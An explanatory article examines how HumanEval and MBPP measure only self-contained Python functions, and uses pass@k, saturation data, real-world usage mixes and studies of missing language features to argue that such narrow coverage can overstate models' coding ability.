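# What HumanEval and MBPP leave untested: the narrow coverage of function-level coding benchmarks

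## What HumanEval and MBPP ask of a model

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. OpenAI published HumanEval in July 2021, and a group at Google published MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a month later. In each exercise, the model has to write a single function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. A grading program runs the function on inputs with known correct outputs, and the score is the percentage of exercises in which every output is correct. Tests built this way are called *function-level benchmarks*, and these two became the standard ones.

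### One problem from each

In HumanEval's first problem, which the documentation of the testing toolkit EvalScope reproduces, the model receives the top of an unfinished function:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
```

This line is the function's signature, which specifies its name, its inputs and the type of its result. The signature is followed by a docstring, the plain-English description that Python programmers put at the start of a function. In this case, the docstring describes a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than the threshold, and it includes two examples. In one, the numbers are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, the threshold is 0.5, and the answer is `False`. The prompt ends after the docstring, and the model writes the rest of the function.

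OpenAI's own answer, the *reference solution*, compares every number with every other number in two nested loops. A model could just as well sort the list and look only at neighbours:

```python
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return any(b - a < threshold for a, b in zip(s, s[1:]))
```

The two answers are both correct but share almost no text, which is the basic reason for running the code instead of comparing it with a reference answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, together with Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. They also tried BLEU, an older score based on textual overlap with the reference, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

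An MBPP problem is terser. One of them asks, in a sentence, for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, and then lists three assertions:

```python
assert check(70) == False
assert check(23) == False
assert check(73) == True
```

An assertion is a line that halts the program with an error if the statement in it is false. (73 qualifies because it is one less than twice its reverse, 37.) The MBPP prompt has no signature, so only the assertions show that the function must be named `check` and take one number. The same assertions are used to grade the model's code. HumanEval's docstrings usually contain an example or two, but its prompts leave out the test code.

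### How the grading works

OpenAI's dataset card lists five fields for each HumanEval record: an identifier, the prompt, the reference solution, the test code and the name of the function to call. The grader joins the prompt, the model's answer and the test code into one program and runs it. In a copy of OpenAI's grading script on Hugging Face, the possible outcomes are "passed", "timed out" and "failed" with an error message. There is no partial credit, so a function that gets seven of eight tests right fails. A pass shows only that the function was right on the tested inputs.

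Chen and colleagues ran the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open network access, because nobody can know in advance what model-written code will do. They also cut each answer off as soon as the model started a new line at the left margin with a class, a second function, a comment, an `if` or a `print`. They did this because Codex tended to keep generating text after it had finished the function, but it also meant that an answer could never contain more than one function body.

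Chat models wrap their code in explanation, so the grader has to extract the code, and some apparent model failures are actually extraction failures. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) measured a first-attempt score of only 73.2% on HumanEval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributed this partly to reasoning text that interfered with extraction.

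### Where the problems came from

HumanEval contains 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The problems were written by hand because Codex had been trained on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and GitHub already hosted solutions to well-known puzzles. More than ten repositories, for example, contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. HumanEval was meant to test whether Codex could turn a docstring into working code. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the problems as about as hard as easy job-interview questions. Difficulty still varies widely. A single answer from the largest Codex model had a 0.9 chance of passing on a problem that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 on one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling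 code.

MBPP is larger and simpler than HumanEval. Austin and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected 974 entry-level programming problems from crowd workers, with three assertions for each problem, and then checked 426 of the problems by hand. They tested models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to see how the ability to write short programs changes with model size.

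Both benchmarks test whether a model can write *self-contained functions*. For example, `def area(w, h): return w * h` is self-contained because it needs nothing beyond its inputs. A function that calls `math.sqrt(2)` is also self-contained, because `math` is part of the *standard library*, the modules that come with Python. A function that calls `numpy.mean(scores)` is not, because NumPy is a *third-party library*, code that other people publish and the user has to install separately. `area` would also stop being self-contained if it multiplied its result by `price_per_metre(region)`, a function defined in another file of the same project, because nobody could write it correctly without knowing that file.

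### What the authors said about scope

Neither group presented its benchmark as a test of programming in general. Chen and colleagues wrote that "coding is a broad activity which involves much more than synthesizing code from docstrings", and gave writing tests and finding and fixing bugs as examples. They also noted that the Python on GitHub includes classes, scripts and configuration files that look nothing like a HumanEval problem, and guessed that this mismatch was lowering Codex's score. So they trained Codex further on stand-alone functions in HumanEval's format, taken from contest websites or traced from open-source projects. The resulting model, Codex-S, scored 37.7% on HumanEval, up from 28.8%.

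"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also tests longer instructions, using docstrings that chain simple string operations drawn from a set of 13, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can chain two such steps can chain ten. An appendix lists what a fuller assessment would have to include, little of which HumanEval measures: vaguer and higher-level requirements, variables that depend on one another, programs that do several things at once, and rules about which information may leak to whom.

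Austin and colleagues, who described their subject as short Python programs, also trained models to predict what a given program would output for a given input. Even the best models were generally unable to do it. Writing a function that passes its tests and working out what a function does were separate skills, at least for the models of 2021.

### pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a correct function on the first try and a broken one on the second. The usual measure, *pass@k*, is the estimated probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests of a problem. The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k solutions and see whether any passes, but the result then swings a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n, counted the c solutions that passed, and calculated

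pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible picks of k solutions that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model writes 10 solutions to a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. (If fewer than k solutions failed, every pick contains a success and the estimate is 1.)

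Chen and colleagues proved that their formula is correct on average: if each solution passes with true probability p, the expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5, gives 0.83. It treats the five picks as if each solution went back into the pool after being drawn, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and the estimate is too low on average.

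Scores depend heavily on k. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100. But a hundred attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one is right, so pass@100 in effect assumes a user who already has the tests. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to choose among 100 solutions, but only 44.5% when the solution with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead. For someone who types a request and uses whatever comes back, pass@1 is the relevant measure, and it is the one most later papers report.

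### From 28.8% to saturation

In 2021 OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models scored close to zero on HumanEval. The openly available GPT-J reached 11.6%, and Codex set the score to beat at 28.8%. The main result first reported on MBPP was 59.6%, for Google's 137-billion-parameter model. That figure counts a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed, so it cannot be compared with Codex's score.

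Arimbur ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 on all of HumanEval and on 257 problems from a cleaned-up subset of MBPP. Each model got one attempt at each problem and, if the code failed, up to four chances to repair it after seeing the error message.

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, after repairs | MBPP, first attempt | MBPP, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
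| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

The first-attempt columns are comparable with the Codex results. Llama 3.1 8B scores more than twice as high as the largest Codex model, with fewer parameters. The repaired scores are more generous because the model has by then received feedback on how its code failed the benchmark's own tests. The low first-attempt scores on MBPP are probably due to the prompt rather than a lack of skill. Arimbur's first prompt contained only a signature and a docstring, without the three assertions that Google's researchers gave their models. After a single error message, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from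 63.8% to 86.8%.

The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the strongest models reached scores of 95% or more on both benchmarks in 2024 or 2025, and it attributes most of the remaining errors to faulty problems. The latest points on its curve are consensus estimates, because no single published number exists for them. The exact scores and dates are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the strongest models score near the maximum.

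At that level a benchmark reaches *saturation*, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines as the point where a test can no longer distinguish between models. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight of the 164 problems, each worth 0.6 percentage points. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error at 95% is about 1.7 points, so a lead of 96% over 94% is little evidence that one model is better. Arimbur advises caution with any gap under two points.

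*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives HumanEval 0.28 and MBPP 0.24 on a combined scale where higher is better, against 0.53 for SWE-bench, which asks models to resolve real issues in large software projects. The paper attributes the low values to training data that already contains the benchmark material. That may well be right, but a test that is too easy would also bunch the top scores together, so the low index doesn't establish the cause. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, compares the spread among the top models' scores with the uncertainty of those scores. By that measure, even LiveCodeBench, a newer coding benchmark designed to take in fresh problems, is highly saturated.

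### Who still uses them

According to Klu's *HumanEval Benchmark*, a software vendor's glossary page, the documents that accompany leading models in 2026 report HumanEval only for base models, if at all. A base model has finished its initial training on raw text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Klu's example is DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026. A missing score is weak evidence on its own, though. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which found similar omissions of older knowledge and mathematics tests, notes that developers may also drop a benchmark to save money or to make a model look better.

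Easy tests are still useful for base models, even though the best models now solve almost all the problems. Researchers who study pretraining need exercises that a small, partly trained model can sometimes get right, because a score stuck at zero can't be used to track progress. In *DAVINCI-LLM*, for example, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model and evaluated it every 5,000 training steps to see when its different abilities levelled off.

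The benchmarks are also cheap to run. Arimbur, an independent researcher, ran five of the seven models through a free service and paid less than $20 for the two Gemini models, including debugging. Arimbur concedes that both benchmarks are relatively easy by 2025 standards, but the experiment needed failures to repair, and the smaller models still produced plenty.

The tests also remain familiar outside research. OpenAI's copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face showed 300,374 downloads in September 2026, including those by automated jobs. In February 2026, *What is HumanEval?* (Caballar and Stryker, 2026), an explainer on IBM's website, introduced the benchmark to newcomers as a check that generated code is accurate and works as intended.

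## How a narrow test can overstate ability

A HumanEval score of 95% means that a model will get about 95% of someone's own requests right only if those requests resemble the benchmark's problems, and a web developer's requests mostly don't. Someone who learns about HumanEval from an explainer like IBM's could easily expect the 95% to apply to their own requests anyway. How far off they are depends on which tasks they bring and how well the model does the tasks the benchmark leaves out.

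### Coverage

A benchmark's *coverage* is the share of the kinds of task in a stated target use that the benchmark contains, and in what proportions. The target use has to be part of the definition. HumanEval covers a good deal of what a student needs for first-year Python exercises, but very little of what the maintainer of an online shop needs, because it has no web pages, no database queries and no changes to existing code. (*Code coverage*, the share of a program's code that its tests execute, is something else.)

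Exam designers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. They ask whether the questions are a fair sample of the subject, a property they call *content validity*. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park has poor content validity, however carefully the examiner marks it. The American psychologist Samuel Messick called this fault *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that the test leaves out important parts of the ability, or "construct", it is supposed to measure. He distinguished it from a second fault, in which scores depend on something outside that ability, as when long word problems in a maths exam penalise slow readers. Coding benchmarks can have this second fault too. Arimbur, for example, partly blamed extraction failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score.

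In *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units*, Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues (2026) compared HumanEval and MBPP with 30 real Python projects. They divided Python into 20 groups of features, such as loops or exception handling, and defined a group's coverage as its share of all the feature uses in a dataset. Half of the groups appear in neither benchmark. The projects are one possible baseline, and the code in them may differ from what people now ask a model to write.

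### The argument and the formula

The claim that narrow coverage inflates a score rests on three premises:

1. A benchmark score averages the model's success over the benchmark's own mix of tasks.
2. The target use has a different mix.
3. The model does worse on the kinds of task that the benchmark lacks or has too few of.

If all three are true, the score is higher than the model's success rate in use. To calculate by how much, sort the tasks into kinds. For each kind i, let vᵢ be its share of the benchmark, wᵢ its share of the target use, and pᵢ the model's success rate on it. The score is then Σvᵢpᵢ, the success rate in use is Σwᵢpᵢ, and the difference between them is

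overstatement = Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)pᵢ.

In a hypothetical case, a benchmark consists entirely of self-contained functions, but the user also needs *context-dependent functions*, which rely on other code in the same file or project, and code that calls third-party libraries.

| Kind of task | Share of benchmark (v) | Share of use (w) | Success rate (p) | (v − w) × p, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 100% | 30% | 95% | +66.5 |
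| Library | 0% | 40% | 60% | −24.0 |
| Context-dependent | 0% | 30% | 50% | −15.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +27.5 |

The model scores 95% on the benchmark but succeeds on only 67.5% of the user's tasks.

When a benchmark contains a single kind of task, the formula simplifies to the share of use the benchmark leaves out multiplied by the gap in success rates, so the overstatement is large only when both are large. In the example, the benchmark leaves out 70% of the use. The model's average success on that part is 55.7%, which is 39.3 points below its score, so the overstatement is again 0.7 × 39.3 = 27.5 points.

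If the success rates are all equal, the overstatement is zero no matter how narrow the benchmark is, because the differences vᵢ − wᵢ always add up to zero. Suppose a later model succeeds on 95%, 93% and 90% of the three kinds. Its success rate in use is 92.7%, and the same benchmark now overstates it by only 2.3 points. A model that did better on the missing kinds would even be understated. So the third premise is a claim about particular models at a particular time, and it can stop being true. (An overstated score may also still put models in the right order, since the formula concerns each model's level and not its rank.)

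### Do models do worse on the missing kinds?

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues tested this by adding new tasks to each benchmark. They had a language model write 440 tasks, starting from source files in the real projects, for 11 groups of features that HumanEval and MBPP lacked or barely touched. All seven models they ran did worse on the expanded benchmarks than on the originals, with drops of 12.54% to 44.82% across pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5.

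The direction of that result is convincing, but its size is not a reliable guide to real success rates.

The researchers matched the mix by counting uses of language features, and one task can use dozens of them, but a score averages over tasks. The new tasks make up 73% of the enlarged HumanEval, and nobody knows whether 73% of real Python tasks need a feature from one of those 11 groups. The new tasks may also be harder for unrelated reasons.

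A second piece of evidence comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well chat models fill gaps in the middle of existing code, as a code editor's autocomplete does. The test used 1,640 exercises made by cutting random stretches out of finished HumanEval solutions. With one of the standard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 56.1% and Llama 3.1 70B on 7.4%. Most failures were formatting errors or repeated code, and few were mistakes of logic. The researchers then told the models to start and end by repeating some of the code on either side of the gap, and used a program to trim the overlap. Success rose to 73.0% for Claude and 49% for Llama. The models hadn't changed, so part of the weakness came from how the researchers had asked. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how well current models fill gaps.

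### Other reasons a score can be too high

The formula assumes that the model's success rate on a given kind of task is the same in the benchmark and in use. If the rate in use is really qᵢ, the total overstatement gains a second term:

Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)pᵢ + Σwᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ).

Narrow coverage affects the first term, the mix of tasks. Easy problems, weak tests and *contamination* (the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data) affect the second term by raising the success rate on a kind of task. Saturation affects neither term, because it concerns only how well a test separates the leading models.

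These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone, as in the following invented benchmarks.

| Problem | A benchmark with only this problem |
|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | New, hard and thoroughly tested puzzles, all of them self-contained Python functions. The best model solves 40%. |
| Low difficulty | New, well-tested tasks in the same mix as the target use, but always the simplest of each kind. The leading models of the day score between 30% and 60%. |
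| Weak tests | New tasks with the right mix and difficulty, but a single test for each, so that some wrong answers pass. Scores range from 40% to 70%. |
| Contamination | Well-tested tasks with the right mix and difficulty, whose answers are in one model's training data. That model scores 80% and its rivals 50%. |
| Saturation | New, well-tested tasks with the right mix and difficulty. The five best models all score 98% or 99% because they can do the work. |

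A saturated benchmark does not necessarily overstate ability. If five models all score near the top, their scores can be accurate even though they don't help anyone choose among the models. A score of 40% on a narrow benchmark looks modest, but it could still overstate how well a model would handle work that consists of library calls.

Fixing one problem with a benchmark can leave others in place. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Beyond Pass@k*. EvalPlus adds test cases to HumanEval so that fewer wrong answers pass, but it keeps the single-function format. LiveCodeBench organises its problems by date to deal with contamination, but it doesn't change the form of the evaluation either. Neither change tests whether a model can call libraries or work in an existing project.

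### Whose tasks set the weights?

The second premise requires data on what people ask models to do. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding-related interactions with its Claude models from one week in April 2025. JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of interactive websites, accounted for 31%. HTML and CSS, which define the structure and look of a page, accounted for 28%, Python for 14%, and the database language SQL for 6%. Building user interface components was among the most common tasks, at 12% of conversations.

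For these users, a benchmark written entirely in Python leaves out at least 86% of the requests. If a model's success rate were ten points lower on those requests than on the benchmark, the score would overstate its ability by at least 8.6 points. For a data scientist who works only in Python, the choice of language would cause no overstatement.

Other groups of programmers use a different mix of languages. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which drew more than 30,000 respondents, 62% reported using JavaScript, and 58% each reported SQL, HTML/CSS and Python. Each respondent could name several languages, so these shares can't serve as weights in the formula. Still, Python is much closer to the web languages in this survey than in Anthropic's data. On the survey's results site, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Python ranks first among languages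 "used for AI", at 39%, though that label could cover building AI systems as well as coding with their help. TypeScript overtook both Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most-used language on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*.

The mix of programming languages varies even between coding *agents*, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a file reader and a command line. *AgentPack* (2025) is a collection of code changes that people made together with these agents. The most common language was TypeScript for Claude Code and Cursor's agent, but Python for OpenAI's Codex agent, a later product that shares its name with the 2021 model. Markdown, a format for documentation, was also near the top, so agents evidently write a lot of text that isn't code.

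Dividing the work by activity makes function-level benchmarks look narrower still. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to the one activity that best described its purpose:

- fixing something broken: 26%
- writing something new: 25%
- operating software, for example deploying or configuring it: 17%
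- planning a change or exploring existing code: 14%
- analysing data or writing prose: 13%
- testing code or directing other agents: 5%

Writing a function from a description belongs in the second group, although a repair can also involve writing new functions.

Most real requests also involve existing code. Copilot Arena, built by Chi and colleagues, is an extension for a popular code editor that shows two models' suggestions side by side and records which one the developer accepts. Over three months, it gathered 11,604 choices from 1,642 users in 103 programming languages. Every request came with surrounding code, and most asked the model to fill a gap. Larger pieces of work usually involve more than one file. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed sets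 of changes to a project) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed several files, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent.

All of these samples have gaps. Anthropic's 2025 data left out business plans and direct API access, and gave equal weight to Claude Code and the chat website, so the language shares partly reflect that weighting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers and found that people wrote all the code themselves in 25% of them. But developers had to install a logging tool to take part, and *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that this limits the sample to a few hundred projects and overrepresents successful work. *AgentLogs* includes failed sessions among its 363,624 tasks, but nearly all of the tasks come from GitHub's Copilot cloud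 agent.

The weights also change quickly. In Anthropic's 2026 data, the share of sessions spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Some of this change probably depends on the models' abilities, because people stop delegating tasks that a model does badly and try new ones when it improves. In Stack Overflow's survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. If developers avoid using AI on live systems because they expect it to fail, weights based on current use will make the model look better than weights based on all the work they would like to delegate. Anyone making a claim about coverage therefore has to specify whether it refers to current use or to all the work developers would like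 to delegate.

Success in use is harder to measure than the mix of requests, because real requests seldom come with a complete set of tests. Anthropic had a model judge each session's outcome from the transcript. For users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 28% to 33% of sessions were successes with hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code, and 91% to 92% were at least partial successes. For novices, the figures were 15% and 77%. The success rate depends on the user as well as the model, and changing the criterion alone can shift it by about 60 percentage points.

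## Which parts of Python the problems exercise

HumanEval and MBPP leave out large parts of Python as well as the web languages, so their gaps matter even to programmers who work only in Python. Two research groups have checked which parts of Python are missing, one by asking people to label the problems and the other by having a language model count language features in the reference solutions. Each group then produced new problems to fill the gaps, and models scored much lower on them. The lists of missing features are fairly reliable, but the low scores are harder to interpret because the new problems also differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to coverage.

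### Labels from five annotators

In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) took 38 programming concepts from three coding-practice websites. They classed 11 as basic (such as variables and file handling), 12 as intermediate (such as recursion and sorting) and 15 as advanced (such as graphs and concurrency). Five postgraduate computer science students then went through all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 164 from MBPP. For each problem, a student chose the concept that mattered most for solving it and rated the problem easy, medium or hard.

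Five basic concepts (mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions) accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample. Advanced concepts made up about 1% of HumanEval and 3% of the MBPP sample. Fourteen concepts never appeared, including classes, linked lists, trees and graphs. By majority vote, 84.8% of the HumanEval problems were rated easy and one was rated hard. In the MBPP sample, 89.6% were rated easy and none were rated hard.

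The one-label rule makes the benchmarks look somewhat narrower than they are, since a problem labelled "mathematics" may also need a loop and a dictionary. The list of concepts is also debatable, since it includes maximum flow (calculating how much can pass through a network of pipes), which matters in programming contests but which many working programmers never meet. The students had experience of competitive programming, so the problems they rated "easy" may not be easy for everyone. All five agreed on the difficulty of only 39% of the HumanEval problems, although four out of five agreed on another 29%.

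### Feature counts from 30 projects

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues measured the benchmarks against real code. They grouped Python features into 20 *knowledge units*, each a set of related capabilities that the language's constructs and APIs offer. The exception-handling unit, for example, covers catching errors, raising them, dealing with several kinds at once, and cleaning up afterwards.

To compile the list, the researchers prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, for Python's knowledge units, and kept prompting it for more until its answers repeated. They removed the units tied to third-party libraries such as pandas and checked the rest against the topics covered in professional Python exams.

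The same model also counted each use of each capability in a piece of code. For example, a file that starts one thread, defines two asynchronous functions and hands one job to a pool of workers has four instances of concurrency. The researchers ran the model on the benchmarks' reference solutions and on 7,573 files from the 30 projects. Two of the researchers also labelled HumanEval's solutions and 200 project files by hand, and the model was 93% accurate against those labels.

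The table gives the share of all counted instances that belongs to each of the main units. The figures for projects are medians.

| Knowledge unit | HumanEval | MBPP | Real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 40.21% | 36.89% | 29.06% |
| Variables | 26.30% | 26.35% | 21.89% |
| Functions | 4.02% | 18.14% | 10.73% |
| Conditions | 13.57% | 7.73% | 10.20% |
| Classes and objects | 0% | 0% | 8.17% |
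| Loops | 8.13% | 6.39% | 5.25% |
| Exception handling | 0.10% | 0.02% | 4.02% |
| Networking | 0% | 0% | 1.26% |
| File handling | 0% | 0% | 0.89% |
| Decorators | 0% | 0% | 0.75% |
| Databases | 0% | 0% | 0.43% |
| Concurrency | 0% | 0% | 0.41% |

Four more units are absent from both benchmarks, and each makes up less than 0.4% of the project code:

- serialization, which converts data to formats such as JSON
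- context managers, which close a file or connection automatically
- generators, which produce values one at a time
- closures, which are functions that remember variables from the function that created them

HumanEval's figure for functions is probably low only because its stored solutions leave out the `def` line, which is part of the prompt. A detector with 93% accuracy could also miss a rare feature, so 0% is better read as "hardly ever". But exception handling is 40 times as common in the projects as in HumanEval, a gap far too large to be a counting error.

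The researchers also report that features such as exception handling are concentrated in a few benchmark tasks but spread widely across project files. That comparison is weaker because a file of several hundred lines is bound to contain more kinds of features than a five-line function.

### 440 new tasks

To rebalance the benchmarks, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues generated about 40 tasks for each of 11 units, the ten absent ones and exception handling. For each unit, they ranked the project files by how often the unit occurred and gave GPT-4o mini one file at a time, starting from the top. They asked the model for a medium-to-hard task that required the unit and had at least six sub-goals, along with a solution and at least five tests. Inputs had to be basic data types so that each task could run outside its original project.

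Each task then had to pass several checks. The larger model GPT-4o judged whether the solution suited the description, the detector confirmed that the solution used the unit, and a program ran the tests. The researchers added tasks in rounds, five per unit, until a statistical test no longer showed a difference between the mix of units in the benchmark and in the projects.

They measured the improvement with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which compares two sets of shares. If pᵢ is a unit's share in the benchmark, qᵢ its share in the projects and mᵢ the average of the two, the distance is

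√(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)).

The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no unit in common. A unit that the benchmark lacks adds qᵢ/2 to the sum under the root. Classes therefore add about 0.04, more than a third of HumanEval's sum. With the new tasks, the distance from the projects fell from 0.335 to 0.118 for HumanEval and from 0.319 to 0.122 for MBPP.

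The table shows how the seven models scored at pass@1.

| Model | HumanEval | New tasks | Enlarged HumanEval | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 80% | 59% | 67% | 16.1% |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 59% | 43% | 49% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 74% | 52% | 60% | 18.8% |
| Granite 3 (8B) | 69% | 47% | 56% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 46% | 63% | 29.7% |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 39% | 16% | 25% | 36.4% |
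| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 17% | 38% | 44.8% |

The drops are relative to the original score. GPT-4o mini, for example, fell 26 percentage points from 89%, a drop of 29.7%. The smallest drop from HumanEval to its enlarged version was Gemma 3's 12.5% at pass@5. Results varied widely between units. On generators, six of the seven models scored 82% or 83%, while on exception handling none scored above 33%.

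### The weight of the new tasks

The size of these drops depends on the weight of the new tasks. They make up 73% of the enlarged HumanEval, but the ten absent units account for about 12.6% of the instances in real projects, or 16.6% if exception handling is included.

GPT-4o mini scores 43 points lower on the new tasks than on HumanEval. The overstatement formula multiplies this gap by the share of real tasks that need one of the 11 units. By that formula, the model's HumanEval score is 31 points too high if the share is 73%, and 7 points too high if it is 16.6%.

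The lower share is probably an underestimate, because someone who doesn't understand classes can't write a program that defines one class and uses forty operators.

The results for MBPP show how much the drop in scores depends on this weight. The same 440 tasks make up only 31% of the enlarged MBPP, because the original MBPP is much larger, and scores there drop by about 4% to 16%. Both enlarged benchmarks match the projects' mix of features almost equally well, with distances of 0.118 and 0.122. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 38% on one and 53% on the other, so matching the mix evidently doesn't determine the score.

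The published averages don't match the task counts. If 440 of the 604 tasks were new, GPT-4o mini's combined score should be about 58%, but the paper gives 63%. The combined scores of the other six models are also too high. The scores would fit if the new tasks had a weight of about 60%, which is the weight they would have if there were only about 250 of them. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

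### Harder tasks, or faulty ones?

The new tasks were meant to be harder than most of HumanEval, since the prompt specified medium-to-hard problems, but some also seem to be faulty. GPT-4o mini wrote all the tasks and their solutions, yet it solved 46% on the first attempt when given only the descriptions. When writing the tasks, it had a source file to work from and could fit the tests to its own solution. If it can't solve a task again from the description alone, the description may well be incomplete.

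The three sample tasks in the paper's appendix also contain inconsistencies. The concurrency task's signature specifies a list of integers as the return type, but its solution returns a single number and the test expects 12. The class task's description calls for a list of products, but the expected output is `ProductB: 150`. The exception-handling task takes a string of comma-separated numbers, but the test printed beneath it is the product test again, possibly because of a mistake in preparing the figure. The researchers reviewed 110 of the 440 tasks by hand and reported that they had resolved any discrepancies.

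A later benchmark, *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026), offers a way to check this. It has 602 Python problems, written by hand in 24 categories, several of which resemble the knowledge units. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Feature | Generated tasks | CodeEval |
|---|---|---|
| Decorators | 71% | 65.9% |
| Concurrency | 58% | 67.4% |
| File handling (CodeEval: file formats) | 22% | 80.0% |
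| Exception handling | 0% | 82.5% |
| Networking (CodeEval: HTTP and web) | 0% | 85.9% |
| Generators (CodeEval: with iterators) | 0% | 89.7% |

The two sets of problems roughly agree on decorators and concurrency and disagree completely on the rest. CodeEval gives partial credit for each test passed, but it averages only 2.4 tests per problem, so a model that failed at least one test on every problem would score below 60%. A model that can write generators in one study can't be completely unable to write them in the other. More likely, something in the generated tasks, or in how the researchers extracted the code, caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to fail. Its 44.8% drop, the largest in the study, is therefore the least trustworthy.

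### PythonSaga's stories

Yadav and colleagues replaced the old problems with a benchmark of 185, also called PythonSaga. It has five problems for each concept, taken from GeeksforGeeks and LeetCode. Two of each five are hard and two are medium by the websites' ratings, whereas the annotators had rated most of HumanEval easy. GPT-4 scored 12.4% at pass@1 and 33.1% at pass@10. At pass@1, GPT-3.5 scored 7.2%, and the best of the open models, which all had 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored 4.1%.

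Unfamiliar concepts do not seem to be the main cause, because GPT-4 also did poorly on the basic ones, which HumanEval covers heavily. Yadav and colleagues found that even with 20 attempts per problem, it solved only 42.3% of the basic problems, compared with 46.6% of the intermediate and 32.8% of the advanced ones. No model solved any problem on basic data structures, one of the five concepts that dominate HumanEval.

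Some of the difficulty comes from the wording. The researchers rewrote each problem by hand as a small story, partly to stop models from recognising it. A LeetCode puzzle about the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter became a question about the longest stretch of cars in a row at a show without a repeated brand. The prompt tells the model to take the brands from the user and print the answer.

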